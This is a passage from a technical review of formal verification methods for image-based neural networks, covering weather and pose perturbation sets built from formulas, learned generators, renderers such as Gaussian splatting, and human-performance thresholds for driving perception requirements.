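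This requires a generator with two properties, independence and continuity. Independence means that moving along one direction changes one thing, so that adding fog doesn't also move the kerb. For weather, Yuan and colleagues train a separate generator for each condition. Continuity means that the picture changes gradually along the segment. To achieve it, they add a training penalty that pushes each intermediate image towards a mixture of the images at the two ends. Under Koschmieder's law, however, such mixtures do not show medium fog. The ordinary training loss works against the penalty here, and they do not report which has the stronger effect.

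They tested a steering network on 500 road pictures of 256 × 128 pixels and reported the percentage for which a verifier proved that the network kept its steering decision. Because the verifier is incomplete, its failures may only reflect loose bounds.

| Condition | Weight 0.2 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 97.5 | 80.3 | 70.9 |
| Fog | 96.2 | 75.2 | 61.7 |

Combined networks have also become easier to specify. Ladner and colleagues describe VNN-LIB 2.0, the query format for the 2026 competition, which allows one property to declare several networks. An engineer can therefore name the generator and the vision network separately in a query, if the tool supports that part of the format.

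### Better pictures make harder proofs

The verifier must analyse the generator's layers as well as those of the vision network. Katz and colleagues reduced their images from 200 × 360 colour pixels to 8 × 16 grey pixels and replaced the original generator with a smaller network trained to imitate it. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) lists both steps among the simplifications that made the proof feasible.

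Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, tested how their method scales on a face-photograph classifier with about 72,000 ReLUs. The experiment varied the direction the head faces, so it provides no evidence about weather. They ran 100 queries with each of several generators. The table includes the FID score, a standard measure of how far generated pictures are from real ones, where lower is better.

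| Part that the verifier processed | Activations | FID | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small generator and whole classifier | 86,000 | 264 | 59 | 41 | 0 |
| Deeper generator and whole classifier | 100,000 | 223 | 66 | 22 | 12 |
| Large generator and whole classifier | 475,000 | 124 | 0 | 21 | 79 |
| Inverted encoder layer and end of classifier | 256 | 225 | 96 | 4 | 0 |

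No proofs succeeded with the generator that made the most realistic pictures. The last row is Hanspal and Lomuscio's own method, which leaves the generator out of the proof. They split the classifier into its early layers, which extract features, and its final layers, which choose the label. They attach an encoder layer after the early layers that converts features into codes and has an exact inverse. The verifier starts from a set of codes, runs the encoder layer backwards to get a set of features, and bounds the outputs of the final layers over that set. A proof took 0.8 seconds on average, compared with about 33 seconds with the small generator.

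In this method, the proof covers only images whose features fall inside the set, and the early layers of the network under test compute those features. If those layers react unusually strongly to real fog, the features may fall outside the set, where the proof does not apply. Hanspal and Lomuscio reply that the early layers and the new layer together are an encoder, like the one in any other learned set. That is fair, but a separate encoder would not share the weaknesses of the network under test.

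Counterexamples also need checking, because the verifier finds a code that the decoder must turn into a picture. On the faces, only 34% of the decoded counterexamples still fooled the classifier, but a short search nearby found a picture that did in every case.

Recent work still needs short codes. *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (2026) verifies a chain of three networks for radio links, in which an encoder compresses the data, a decoder rebuilds it and a third network uses the result. The disturbance is radio noise instead of weather, but the proof also has to pass through a decoder. The method proved 44% of 600 properties, and codes of 16 numbers were easier to prove robust than codes of 64.

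Diffusion models would make more convincing snow but fit this scheme badly. They start from random noise with as many values as the picture, or as a compressed version of it, and remove the noise in repeated passes through a large network. With 20 passes, the verifier would have to bound 20 copies of that network before reaching the vision network, and it would have to handle thousands of noise values instead of a few latent variables. Fixing the noise and varying only a weather setting would remove the extra variables, but the verifier would still have to bound all 20 copies.

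### Images that the generator cannot produce

A proof over a learned set covers only the images the generator can produce. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that GCERT cannot certify changes absent from the generator's training data. They suggest retraining the generator, and found that a few dozen images were enough to do so.

In response to this concern, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues that a failed proof is informative, because an engineer can inspect the verifier's counterexample and judge whether the vision network or the generator is at fault. This works when the generator produces bad images, but not when it leaves something out. If a decoder blurs away the raindrops, the vision network's task becomes easier and the proof succeeds, so there is no counterexample to inspect. Hanspal and Lomuscio warn that verification may then wrongly suggest that the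 network is insensitive to the missing change.

GCERT's comparison with DeepG, which encloses rotated images between linear bounds, has the same weakness. For digits rotated by up to 30 degrees, GCERT's bounds on each pixel were 0.075 apart on average and DeepG's were 0.120 apart. DeepG's bounds contain every rotated image, but GCERT's are only guaranteed to contain the images its generator produces, so if the generator rotates a digit slightly wrongly, the correct image may lie outside them.

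To measure what a generator misses, Katz and colleagues use a verifier to find, for each training image, the closest image that the generator can produce at the same position and heading. They compare generators by the distances between these pairs of images. Pictures of the closest matches also showed signs of mode collapse in one of their small generators, which means that it produced too little variety.

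The engineer can include such a distance in the set by adding an error term, which lets every pixel differ from the generator's output by up to some limit. This adds a small norm ball around each generated image. In the two-pixel example, if each pixel may be off by 0.02, the lowest output falls from 0.15 to 0.11 and the requirement still holds. At 0.03, the lowest output falls to 0.09 and the proof fails.

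For real images, the error term may have to be very large. Wong and Kolter's mean squared error of 0.005 over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image corresponds to a Euclidean distance of about 3.9, if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Benchmarks for CIFAR-10 classifiers commonly use a distance of 0.5, and certifying even that is hard. An error term large enough to cover the average corrupted image would therefore make almost every proof fail.

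A margin on the network's output is more practical. In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang assume that replacing an image with its reconstruction changes the steering command by at most a small amount, and they aim for about 1%. An engineer could tighten the steering limit by that amount before running the proof. But the 1% is a training target measured on sample images, so the guarantee depends on how representative the sample is. They also enlarge their sets of codes by 0.05 in every direction, which adds generated images but cannot add an image that the generator is unable to produce.

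### A radius without a unit

An ODD may permit fog down to a visibility of 200 metres, but a latent radius of 28 does not correspond to any visibility in metres. The radius depends on the training as well as on the condition. Wong and Kolter trained on the same CIFAR-10 corruptions using three ways of pairing the images and obtained radii of 28, 34 and 28. For the lighting photographs, the radius was 17, 25 or 21 depending on the resolution, although the lighting was the same. A smaller radius does not mean lighter snow either, since the ball of radius 5 contains no snow at all. A safety engineer therefore cannot check whether the range is too narrow.

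The main response is to label latent directions. Hanspal and Lomuscio use labels to train selected numbers in the latent code, so that 0 means a change is absent and 1 means it is fully present. They check this by testing whether the other labelled numbers stay low when one is high, and by running a separate detector on generated images to see whether the intended change appears. Longer codes made it harder to train for both good images and distinct changes, and the detector then found the intended change less often.

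A label from 0 to 1 identifies the condition but has no unit. The same is true of the weights in Yuan and colleagues' driving test, where nobody has established what visibility a fog weight of 0.8 represents.

Parameshwaran and Wang instead label regions of codes by steering command. They encode simulator pictures into eight latent variables, collect the codes of pictures that call for, say, a right turn, and draw the smallest convex shape around them. A verifier can then usually check in less than a second that the network steers right throughout the region. The region is defined by the required steering command rather than by the weather. For one test, the training pictures had between 80% and 120% of their original brightness, but the region may not contain every such picture. They describe it as an under-approximation because it is built from limited samples and leaves out unusual ones.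 Their formula sorts the pictures by the tested network's own output, although elsewhere they describe the labels as commands recorded from the simulator's autopilot. An engineer should use the autopilot's commands, since otherwise a picture that the network steers wrongly would help define the region for the wrong command.

Katz and colleagues' generator comes closest to solving the problem, because two of its inputs are a distance in metres and an angle in degrees. The same design could take visibility or illumination as an input if somebody measured it for every training photograph. The ODD would then set the range of that input, and latent variables would account for the remaining variation, such as the pattern of the clouds. The limits on the latent variables would still need a separate justification.

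It is unclear what to measure for snow. An ODD can limit snowfall to a rate in millimetres per hour, but whether snow falling at that rate covers the road depends on the road's temperature. The share of the lane markings that snow hides would describe the image better, but someone would then have to work out how that share relates to the snowfall limit in the ODD.

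## Computing the set with a renderer

A renderer, the program that draws the images in a simulator, takes inputs in the kind of units that an ODD uses. An engineer sets the sun's height in degrees and the camera's position in metres, and the renderer computes every pixel, including the parallax of a nearby post and the strip of building behind it. The argument for this approach is that an ODD describes a world with a camera in it, so the images should come from that description rather than from whatever photographs are available. Each image also comes with its correct answer, because the camera's position is one of the inputs.

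A verifier needs limits on every pixel that hold for all the camera positions in question. These limits are hard to prove because a renderer is a long program, and a pixel can jump from one colour to another when one object passes in front of another. Researchers have obtained such limits by using very simple scenes, by bounding each step of a realistic renderer, or by running a renderer twice and joining the two pictures.

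### Every state of a small world

A proof around a labelled photograph shows that the network's answer is stable, but not that it is correct, because the correct answer is defined only for the photograph itself. *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (Yang and Rinard, 2019) instead defines a state space, which contains every relevant state of the world, and an observation process, which gives the images a camera can record in each state. For each state, a function also gives the true value of the quantity the network has to estimate. The set to verify is every image the camera could record in any of these states, so no labelled photograph is needed.

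Their scene is a straight road with a centre line and two side lines under a black sky. They suggest treating one unit of length as roughly 5 cm, which puts the camera 1 metre above the road. The camera can move up to 2 metres to either side of the centre line and turn up to 60 degrees either way. A small network receives a 32 × 32 greyscale picture and estimates the camera's offset and angle. Their algorithm, Tiler, works as follows.

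1. It cuts the state space into tiles of 0.1 units by 0.1 degrees, which gives 960,000 tiles.
2. For each tile, it follows the ray from each pixel to the road and finds the darkest and brightest surface that the ray can hit as the camera moves within the tile.
3. A solver computes the lowest and highest estimate the network can give when every pixel varies within its range.
4. Tiler compares these estimates with the true values in the tile. If the true offset lies between 10.0 and 10.1 and the estimate between 9.8 and 10.4, the error is at most 0.4.

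The second step treats pixels as independent, as a norm ball does, but most pixels hardly vary within a tile because it is only 5 mm wide.

Yang and Rinard proved that the offset error never exceeds 12.66 units (about 63 cm) and the angle error never exceeds 7.13 degrees for any picture this camera can take in this world. In 99% of the state space, the offset error stays below 2.65 units (13 cm). They also tested sample positions and found actual errors of up to 9.12 units and 4.08 degrees, so the large bounds mostly reflect large errors that the network makes in a few places.

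The proof took 15 hours on 40 processors. Each additional parameter multiplies the number of tiles, so adding fog density and the distance to a car ahead, with 100 steps each, would have lengthened the proof to about 17 years. Yang and Rinard expect the method to suit problems with few parameters and a camera that can be modeled precisely.

The tiles can also detect some pictures from outside the modelled world. If a picture taken in operation lies outside all 960,000 boxes, the modelled world cannot have produced it, perhaps because there is a lorry on the road or it is raining. A picture inside a box may still be one that the modelled world cannot produce, because the boxes contain such pictures too.

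### Signs and runway markings

Traffic signs and runway markings are flat, and published standards fix their dimensions, so an exact renderer for them is short. Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) write one as a network in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*. It takes the six numbers of a camera pose and outputs a black-and-white picture of the target. Drawing a stop sign takes eight polygons. The network needs no training, because all its parameters follow from the camera's focal length and resolution and from the corners of the target. This removes the main worry about the learned generators, that they may have learned the wrong pictures. The researchers note that an ordinary renderer would draw the same images, and that the network form only makes the operations accessible to the tools that compute bounds.

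Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026), in *Perception with Guarantees*, use the same kind of model to estimate the pose without a network. They divide the space of poses into boxes in advance and compute, for each box, every pixel that the target could cover from some pose in it. When a picture arrives, the program discards each box whose pixels cannot account for the picture, then uses the positions of the target's corners to narrow the remaining boxes. The region that remains is certain to contain the true pose as long as the assumptions hold. These include a limit on how many pixels noise has flipped, and an event-based camera, which reacts to changes in brightness and so detects edges reliably. Neither method describes what the road behind the sign looks like, and neither applies to an ordinary colour picture of a street.

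### A range of poses through a realistic renderer

Realistic scenes need another kind of renderer. In Gaussian splatting, a program fits many thousands of fuzzy blobs to photographs of a place. Each blob is a three-dimensional bell curve with a position, a shape, a colour and an opacity. The renderer draws a picture from these blobs in four steps.

1. It converts each blob's position and shape from world coordinates to coordinates relative to the camera.
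2. It projects the blob onto the image plane, where it becomes a flat ellipse.
3. For each pixel, it calculates the blob's effective opacity a, which is highest at the centre of the ellipse and falls off towards the edge. This requires the inverse of the 2 × 2 matrix that describes the ellipse.
4. It sorts the blobs by distance and blends them. A blob with colour c contributes c·a, multiplied by (1 − a) for each blob in front of it.

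*Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) applies this procedure to a whole range of camera poses at once. It uses CROWN, a widely used bounding method, to bound each intermediate quantity between two linear functions of the pose, much as a verifier bounds the neurons of a network. Most of the operations are sums and products, which are fairly easy to bound, but inverting the matrix and sorting the blobs are harder.

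Inverting the matrix gives loose bounds for long, thin blobs. In one example from Li and colleagues, moving the camera changes an entry of the matrix only from 0.316 to 0.320, but the bounds on the corresponding entry of the inverse run from 38 to 52. They approximate the inverse by a series around the middle of the range and add a bound on the remaining error. They also retrained a scene with a penalty on thin blobs, which made the bounds visibly tighter, so how a scene is built affects what can be proved about it.

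Sorting is a problem when the program cannot determine which blob is in front. Suppose two white blobs have effective opacities 0.8 and 0.5, and the second is always 1 metre behind the first. The camera's position is uncertain by 1 metre either way, so the first distance lies between −1 and 1 and the second between 0 and 2, measured from a reference point. Because these intervals overlap, a program that bounds each sorted position separately must allow for either blob in either position. It then bounds the pixel's brightness between 0.6 and 1.2, where 1 is white. The true value is always 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Li and colleagues replace the sorting with a comparison for each pair of blobs. Because the difference between the two distances is always 1 metre, the uncertainty cancels and the bound is exactly 0.9.

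The result is a lower image with the darkest value of every pixel and an upper image with the brightest. Any picture the renderer can draw from a pose in the range lies between the two. These bounds account for parallax and for objects that hide each other, whereas a geometric formula could move only one plane correctly.

### How loose the images are

A second paper, *Abstract Rendering* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025), extends the method to neural radiance fields, which store a scene in a network that gives the colour and opacity of each point in space. The researchers measured looseness as the average distance between the lower and upper images over the three colour channels, which is 0 if every pixel is exactly known and 1.73 if each could be anything from black to white. For comparison, they rendered many sample poses and measured the gap between the darkest and brightest values that occurred.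 The table shows results for Gaussian splats.

| Scene | Blobs | Change of pose | Picture | Minutes | Computed gap | Sampled gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 46,108 | yaw, 5.7° | 50 × 50 | 17 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Toy bulldozer | 43,543 | yaw, 5.7° | 80 × 80 | 22 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| Street with trees | 113,368 | 10 m | 72 × 72 | 24 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Garden | 524,407 | 0.5 m | 100 × 100 | 20 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
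| Airport | 617,371 | roll, 1.5° | 160 × 160 | 27 | 0.56 | 0.21 |

The true gap lies between the last two columns, since sampling can miss extremes. Ji and colleagues report that their bounds exceed the sampled ones by up to 3%. That is roughly true for the chair, but at the airport the computed gap is more than twice the sampled one. These results also depend on dividing the pose range into pieces. In the earlier paper, the program bounded a 5 cm movement in the garden without dividing it, and the computed gap was 1.10, compared with 0.08 from sampling.

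Radiance fields gave somewhat tighter bounds. The points along a ray have a fixed order, so the program can blend from back to front and use each opacity only once. In a five-point example, this bounded the brightness between 0.826 and 0.926, while the standard formula gave 0.780 to 1.029. Random samples ranged from 0.831 to 0.922.

A gap of 0.56 lets an average pixel vary by about a third of the full scale in each channel, and no network withstands that when all pixels vary independently. Ji and colleagues therefore used far smaller pieces to get a proof. They tested whether a CIFAR-10 classifier always recognised an airplane viewed from a circle 40 metres away. They cut the circle into 62,832 pieces, each about 4 mm long, and the computation took 19 hours. The classifier was right at all sampled poses in 96.0% of the pieces, and the verifier certified 74.5%. For a car the figures were 96.3%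 and 76.7%, and for a truck 71.8% and 31.9%. The truck's certified share is low partly because the classifier made errors at sampled poses in more than a quarter of the pieces.

The same team certified a network that estimates its position and one that draws a box around an object, both for a camera moving along a line. The share of pieces certified ranged from 22% to 80%.

These proofs cover a single parameter. Varying more parameters would increase the number of pieces, as it did for the geometric methods when all six pose parameters varied, and each piece here takes far more computation. Ji and colleagues list two other limits. Each pixel has its own bound, so the set doesn't capture how neighbouring pixels change together, and the proof assumes that the reconstructed scene is accurate. For the airport, the reported image quality corresponds to a typical error of about 0.11 per pixel value.

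A safety engineer would also want to vary the weather. The two papers change the hue of a whole scene or the colour, position and opacity of its trees, but they do not include fog or a moving sun. Fog looks feasible because the renderer already computes each blob's distance, and Koschmieder's law needs only exponentials, products and sums, which the method can bound. A moving sun is harder because the colours that the program fits to photographs already include the light and shadows from when they were taken.

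### Two frames from the same place

Ghalan and colleagues avoid the problem of bounding a renderer by never looking inside it. They use the driving simulator CARLA, place the camera at a point on the route, and capture one frame in clear weather and another in, say, fog. Their perturbation set is the straight line between the two:

x(s) = clear + s · (condition − clear), for s between 0 and 1.

At s = 0 the picture is the clear frame, at s = 1 it is the rendered fog, and in between it is a blend of the two. The set has one parameter and is linear, so a single added layer represents it exactly, as it did for haze. The renderer can be arbitrarily complex because the verifier receives only the two pictures. The network shrinks and crops its input, but both operations are linear, so blending the pictures before or after them gives the same result.

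The researchers drove a simulated Tesla Model 3 at a constant 20 miles per hour while a network steered using a front camera. For each of two roads, a highway loop and an urban arterial with tighter corners, they trained one network on clear weather only and one on a mixture of clear weather, fog, night and low sun. The four networks have between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs, and each learned by imitating a larger network.

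A sustained steering error must not use up the car's 0.668 m margin in the lane. A constant error Δ turns the car steadily, moving it sideways by v²T²Δ/(2L) after T seconds, where v is the speed and L is the distance between the axles. With L = 3.005 m and T = 1.85 s, the largest tolerable error is 0.84 degrees, or 0.0120 of the car's 70-degree steering limit. T is how long an error lasts before the car corrects it or leaves the lane. The team fitted T on the highway, from the steering bias at which laps began to fail, and used the same value on the arterial.

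At each camera position, CROWN bounds how far the condition can move the steering from the network's output on the clear frame. The researchers average these deviations along the route and certify the network if the average stays within 0.0120 for every choice of strengths s, which can vary between positions. They average because a spike that reverses within a few frames hardly moves the car. When they tested the worst single frame instead, they rejected networks that drove without trouble. Cutting s into 16 pieces also mattered, because with only four, one bound was 1.07 times the tolerance.

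Each case took a few minutes on a graphics processor, about as long as driving it in the simulator. The table leaves out clear weather, for which the deviation is zero by definition.

| Road and training | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | stayed in lane, certified | left lane, refused | left lane, refused |
| Highway, mixed | stayed in lane, certified | stayed in lane, certified | stayed in lane, certified |
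| Arterial, clear only | left lane, refused | left lane, refused | left lane, refused |
| Arterial, mixed | stayed in lane, refused | stayed in lane, refused | stayed in lane, certified |

The verifier and the simulator agree in all six highway cases, but this is weak evidence because the team had fitted T to the same road. They agree in four of six cases on the arterial, which is a fairer test.

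The mixed-trained network, one of the four, drifted 0.668 m from the lane centre in low sun, which is the entire margin, and still received a certificate. The certificate limits only the steering error that low sun adds relative to clear weather, where the same network already drifted about 0.4 m.

### Failures at intermediate strengths

For the network trained only on clear weather, Ghalan and colleagues calculated the average steering deviation on the arterial when one strength s applies to the whole road. The deviation was 0.69 of the tolerance in full fog and 0.37 in full low sun, so a check of the rendered conditions alone would have passed both. But the deviation was largest at intermediate strengths, reaching 1.01 times the tolerance in fog at s = 0.41 and 1.87 times in low sun at s = 0.60.

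This is the reason to verify a range instead of its endpoints. The low-sun result shows this clearly, but the fog result is marginal. The tolerance depends on 1/T², so if T were about 0.01 seconds shorter, the fog deviation would fall back inside the limit.

Ghalan and colleagues also say that the intermediate strengths explain why this network left its lane on every lap in both conditions. That doesn't follow, because the laps were driven in the rendered fog and low sun at s = 1, where the calculated deviation was well inside the tolerance. Something else must have pushed the car out of its lane. Averaging over the lap may hide a large error in one corner. Once the car begins to drift, its camera also captures the road from positions that are not among the 133 in the calculation. The verifier was right not to certify these two cases, but the car may have failed for a different reason. Nobody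 has yet driven the car at the intermediate strengths, but the researchers plan to.

### Clean drives that the verifier refused

Both disagreements involve the mixed-trained network on the arterial, one in fog and one at night. The network held its lane on every lap, and no single strength applied to the whole road pushes its average deviation outside the tolerance. But the certificate must also hold when the strength varies by position, and Ghalan and colleagues found combinations of strengths that bring the average to 1.18 times the tolerance in fog and 1.21 times at night. These averages come from the network's actual steering on those pictures, so loose bounds cannot explain the disagreements.

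It is less clear that the pictures matter. CARLA applies fog evenly along a road, so no lap in the simulator could reproduce these assignments. Real fog is patchy, but the positions are only about 14 metres apart, and the worst assignment uses whichever strength does the most harm at each one. Darkness does not vary this way except under street lamps.

The existing bounds could answer the more realistic question with almost no extra computation. If the condition is uniform along the road, an engineer can add up the bounds for the same piece of s at all 133 positions and take the worst of the 16 totals. Limiting how much s may change between neighbouring positions would cover patchy fog.

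The refusals also depend on T. The team reports that every highway verdict holds over a range of T that includes 1.5 seconds, a typical reaction time for a surprised driver. On the arterial, a T of 1.5 seconds would reduce both deviations to about 0.8 of the tolerance. There is still reason to take the refusals seriously, because the researchers trained sixteen more mixed-weather networks for the arterial and drove 83 laps with them under a stricter limit, and none passed. Even the large network that these networks imitated used 70% to 77% of the lane margin in fog.

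### What the researchers abandoned

Before choosing the two-frame set, the team tried a fog formula based on Koschmieder's law, but dropped it because the network overreacted to it. The formula matched CARLA's fog with an R² of 0.848, meaning it accounted for about 85% of the variation in pixel values on the road. Formulas for night failed in the same way. The earlier two-pixel example shows how a close match can still change the output. If the formula makes one pixel 0.02 too bright and the other 0.02 too dark, the pictures look the same, but the output moves by 0.04, which is 40% of the distance to its limit.

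They also tried real photographs from the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences, which pairs each picture taken in bad weather with a clear view of the same place. The two pictures come from separate drives, so a line between them would also include changes in viewpoint and scene. The approach failed for rain because a line from the clear frame to one rainy frame contains only the streaks in that frame.

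### A blend is not a thinner fog

Their objection to the fog formula also applies to the blends, because the simulator drew only the pictures at the two ends of each line. Suppose the full condition is fog that follows Koschmieder's law, with a visibility of 50 metres. At s = 0.41, a surface 10 metres away looks as it would at a visibility of about 150 metres, while a surface 100 metres away in the same picture looks as it would at about 570 metres. The blend matches no single fog because, like the uniform haze formula, it keeps the same share of the clear picture at every distance.

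The set also leaves out the fogs that occur. For example, two dark surfaces of brightness 0.2 could stand at 10 and 100 metres in fog of brightness 0.8 with a visibility of 100 metres. For every value of s, the blend gives at least one of them a brightness that differs by 0.07 or more from its true brightness in that fog. Much smaller pixel changes can make a network fail. A network could therefore pass on every blend and still fail in medium fog. A failure at s = 0.41 would also not rule out that the network drives well in every fog that exists.

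How well a blend matches a change in lighting depends on what changes. Light from different sources adds up, so when a street lamp brightens and nothing else changes, the pictures in between are blends, once the engineer has converted the stored pixel values to amounts of light. A blend can't reproduce the moving shadows of a sinking sun. In CARLA's low-sun condition, the terrain puts the whole arterial in shadow. Halfway to that condition, a shadow edge would lie across the road, but the blend shows a road that is evenly half dark. The failure at s = 0.60 occurs on a picture of this kind.

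Ghalan and colleagues could apply their own test here by rendering fog at half density and checking whether the network's steering on it agrees with its steering on the blends. They do not report having done this.

More renders would remove much of the error for fog. With 17 densities between clear air and a visibility of 50 metres, and linear interpolation between neighbouring densities, the error for the surface at 100 metres falls to about 0.01. The verifier would still bound 16 pieces at each position, so the proof would take no more computation than before. A moving shadow needs many more renders, because whenever its edge moves several pixels between renders, the blend shows two faint edges instead of one sharp one.

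## Starting from the requirement and from human performance

Whether engineers use a formula, a learned generator or a renderer, someone has to decide which conditions to model and how strong to make them. The person who runs the verifier has a reason to choose narrow ranges, which Durand and colleagues found much easier to prove, and to leave out difficult conditions, as Ghalan and colleagues did with rain. Both teams reported this, but an engineer who receives only the proofs can't tell whether a range was set by road conditions or by what the verifier could handle.

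Engineers can instead fix the conditions and their ranges before running the verifier, taking them from the hazard analysis and a standard outside the network. If nobody can verify the network over a range, that range stays on the list as an unmet requirement. Engineers can write each requirement before the network exists, give it to two competing suppliers, and keep it when either of them retrains. Each requirement also sets an upper limit on its range, which matters because a network can give the right answer for images that no longer show anything, as in Paterson and colleagues' haze tests.

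Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) developed this approach in the most detail in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*. Their rule is that a change to an image that does not affect a person's decision should not affect the network's. A driving network takes over a task from a person, so they treat human performance as the minimum acceptable standard. This standard also suits roads, because authorities choose the size of signs and the colour of lights to suit human eyes.

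### From 1,470 hazards to eight transformations

Hu and colleagues began with the online version of Zendel and colleagues' checklist, which has 1,470 entries. They removed entries about the vision algorithm, the number of cameras and changes over time, because a single transformed image cannot represent those. This left 954 entries.

They then looked for software that could produce the remaining hazards. Two libraries, Albumentations and ImageNet-C, offered 50 distinct image transformations. Of these, 45 matched an entry in the checklist, and 31 of those could vary continuously in strength. Several transformations often matched the same entry, so the team studied one per entry. The final eight were contrast, brightness, defocus blur, frost, JPEG compression, Gaussian noise, a shift in the red, green and blue channels, and colour jitter, which changes brightness, contrast, saturation and hue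 together.

The cut from 31 to eight loses a lot. The group's supplementary list, *Transformations Collection*, puts snow, fog and frost under one entry, the texture of the medium, so frost represents the other two. But the library's frost is a pattern laid over the picture, while fog hides distant objects more than near ones, so a limit measured on one is weak evidence about the other. Defocus blur also represents motion blur. The list rejects the available shadow effect and one of two snow effects as unrealistic. Available software therefore still influenced the choice of conditions, though less than a verifier would have.

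Even so, the selection leaves a record that connects each transformation to a hazard, so other engineers can dispute each choice. *PerturbationDrive* (2026), a framework for testing driver-assistance systems, offers 38 static perturbations. Its developers chose a standard set by inspecting the images and keeping the perturbations that preserved the scene. This method is quicker, but makes it harder to tell afterwards what the set is missing.

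### A scale for visible change

The team did not want to state ranges in the software's own settings. The same brightness setting can wash out a bright photograph and make a dark one easier to read. They measured the resulting image instead, using visual information fidelity (VIF), an existing formula that estimates how much of the information a viewer could extract from the original survives in the changed version. Their measure of visual change is

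Δv = 1 − VIF,

so 0 means that nothing is lost and 1 that everything is. They also set Δv to 0 if a second formula judges the change invisible, or if the change improves the picture.

VIF compares contrast at several scales and treats the viewer's eye as a source of noise. Δv measures changes as different as reduced contrast and added noise in the same units. In an image patch where the variance of the contrast is 100 times the variance of the eye's noise, the information available is proportional to log(1 + 100). Halving the contrast divides its variance by four, which leaves log(1 + 25), or 71% of the original information, so Δv is 0.29. Adding image noise with nine times the variance of the eye's noise instead leaves log(1 + 100/10), or 52%, so Δv is 0.48.

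This method works only for changes that amount to lost contrast plus added noise in each part of the image. Turning the camera moves detail without destroying it, so Δv cannot measure yaw, and the method gives no range for a misaligned camera.

### Finding where people start to fail

*Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, an earlier position paper by Hu, Salay and colleagues (2020), proposed setting ranges with such formulas alone, whereas the team's 2022 study asked people. For one street photograph, the visibility formula classified Gaussian noise with a variance of up to 0.067 as invisible. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is a standard deviation of 0.26, which is easy to see.

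About 2,000 participants on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk labeled photographs as "car" or "not car". Each photograph appeared for 200 milliseconds, with a noise pattern between photographs. The short view was meant to make the comparison with a network fair. For each transformation, the researchers made 1,000 pairs of original and transformed images and collected five answers for every image. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. This produced 40,000 answers on transformed images and 40,000 on originals.

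The team sorted the answers by visual change, divided the scale into equal intervals and smoothed the results. For each interval, they used a statistical test to compare people's accuracy on the transformed images with their accuracy on the originals. The threshold is the visual change at which accuracy first drops significantly. A second threshold is the visual change at which people stop giving the same answer to the transformed image as to the original, whether or not that answer was right.

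| Transformation | ImageNet: accuracy | ImageNet: same answer | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | not studied | not studied |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | not studied | not studied |
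| Colour channels | 0.82 | 0.67 | not studied | not studied |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | not studied | not studied |

Defocus blur could remove 98% of the information, as measured by Δv, before people became worse at spotting cars. The thresholds at which performance dropped range from 0.48 to 0.98, depending on the transformation. Δv therefore doesn't measure difficulty equally well for every transformation, and each one needs its own experiment.

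Some of the thresholds look unstable. For contrast, people's answers on ImageNet became inconsistent long before their accuracy fell, while on CIFAR-10 their accuracy fell first. The paper's text also gives 0.8 and 0.86 for brightness, where its table has 0.87 for both. Hu and colleagues checked stability by repeating the estimate on two random subsets, each with 60% of the images, and found no meaningful difference. This is a mild test, because the two subsets must share at least 20% of the full dataset, and the team compared both with the full data that contains them.

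The thresholds also depend on the size of the experiment. If people are right 95% of the time on originals and an interval contains 250 answers, the test detects a drop of about 2.3 percentage points. With 2,500 answers it would detect a drop of 0.7 points, so the threshold would move down even if human performance stayed the same. Defining the threshold as a fixed loss in accuracy, say two points, would avoid this.

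### What "machine-verifiable" means here

Hu and colleagues call their requirements machine-verifiable, and a program can check them by sampling. It draws 200 batches of 50 photographs, transforms each photograph by a random amount within the threshold, runs the network, and compares average accuracy with that on the originals. The network passes if the test shows with 95% confidence that accuracy is no lower. The 2020 paper states that tests can show that a network breaks a requirement, but only formal verification could prove that it meets one.

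The first obstacle to such a proof is that a verifier based on bounds needs limits on pixels or on the parameters of a formula, and "all images with Δv up to 0.87" provides neither. VIF is a ratio of sums of logarithms, and the images within this limit form a curved region that these tools do not accept as input.

For a transformation with one parameter, an engineer can get around this by having a program raise the strength on a given anchor image until Δv reaches the threshold. As long as Δv only rises with strength, the set is an ordinary parameter range. Brightness may not even need a verifier. Stored pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, which *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) uses to shrink the search for failures. A uniform increase in brightness therefore has at most 255 steps, and a computer can run the network on every one. Colour jitter is harder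 because it has four parameters. The combinations below Δv = 0.48 form an irregular region, so a box of parameter ranges must either leave some of them out or include images that people could not read.

The second obstacle is that the requirement concerns an average over many images. As with the random camera angles, a network that fails only in a narrow band of strengths can still have a good average, though a verifier would find a counterexample. Requiring a proof on each anchor could also be stricter than the human standard. People may lose sight of a small, distant car well before Δv reaches 0.87, and the data are not enough to locate that point because each transformed image has only five answers at a single strength.

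### Thirteen models, none of which passed

None of the 13 image classifiers met any requirement with 95% confidence, though this result is weaker evidence than it sounds. Hu and colleagues were not surprised, since nobody had trained the networks on the full range of image changes that people tolerate.

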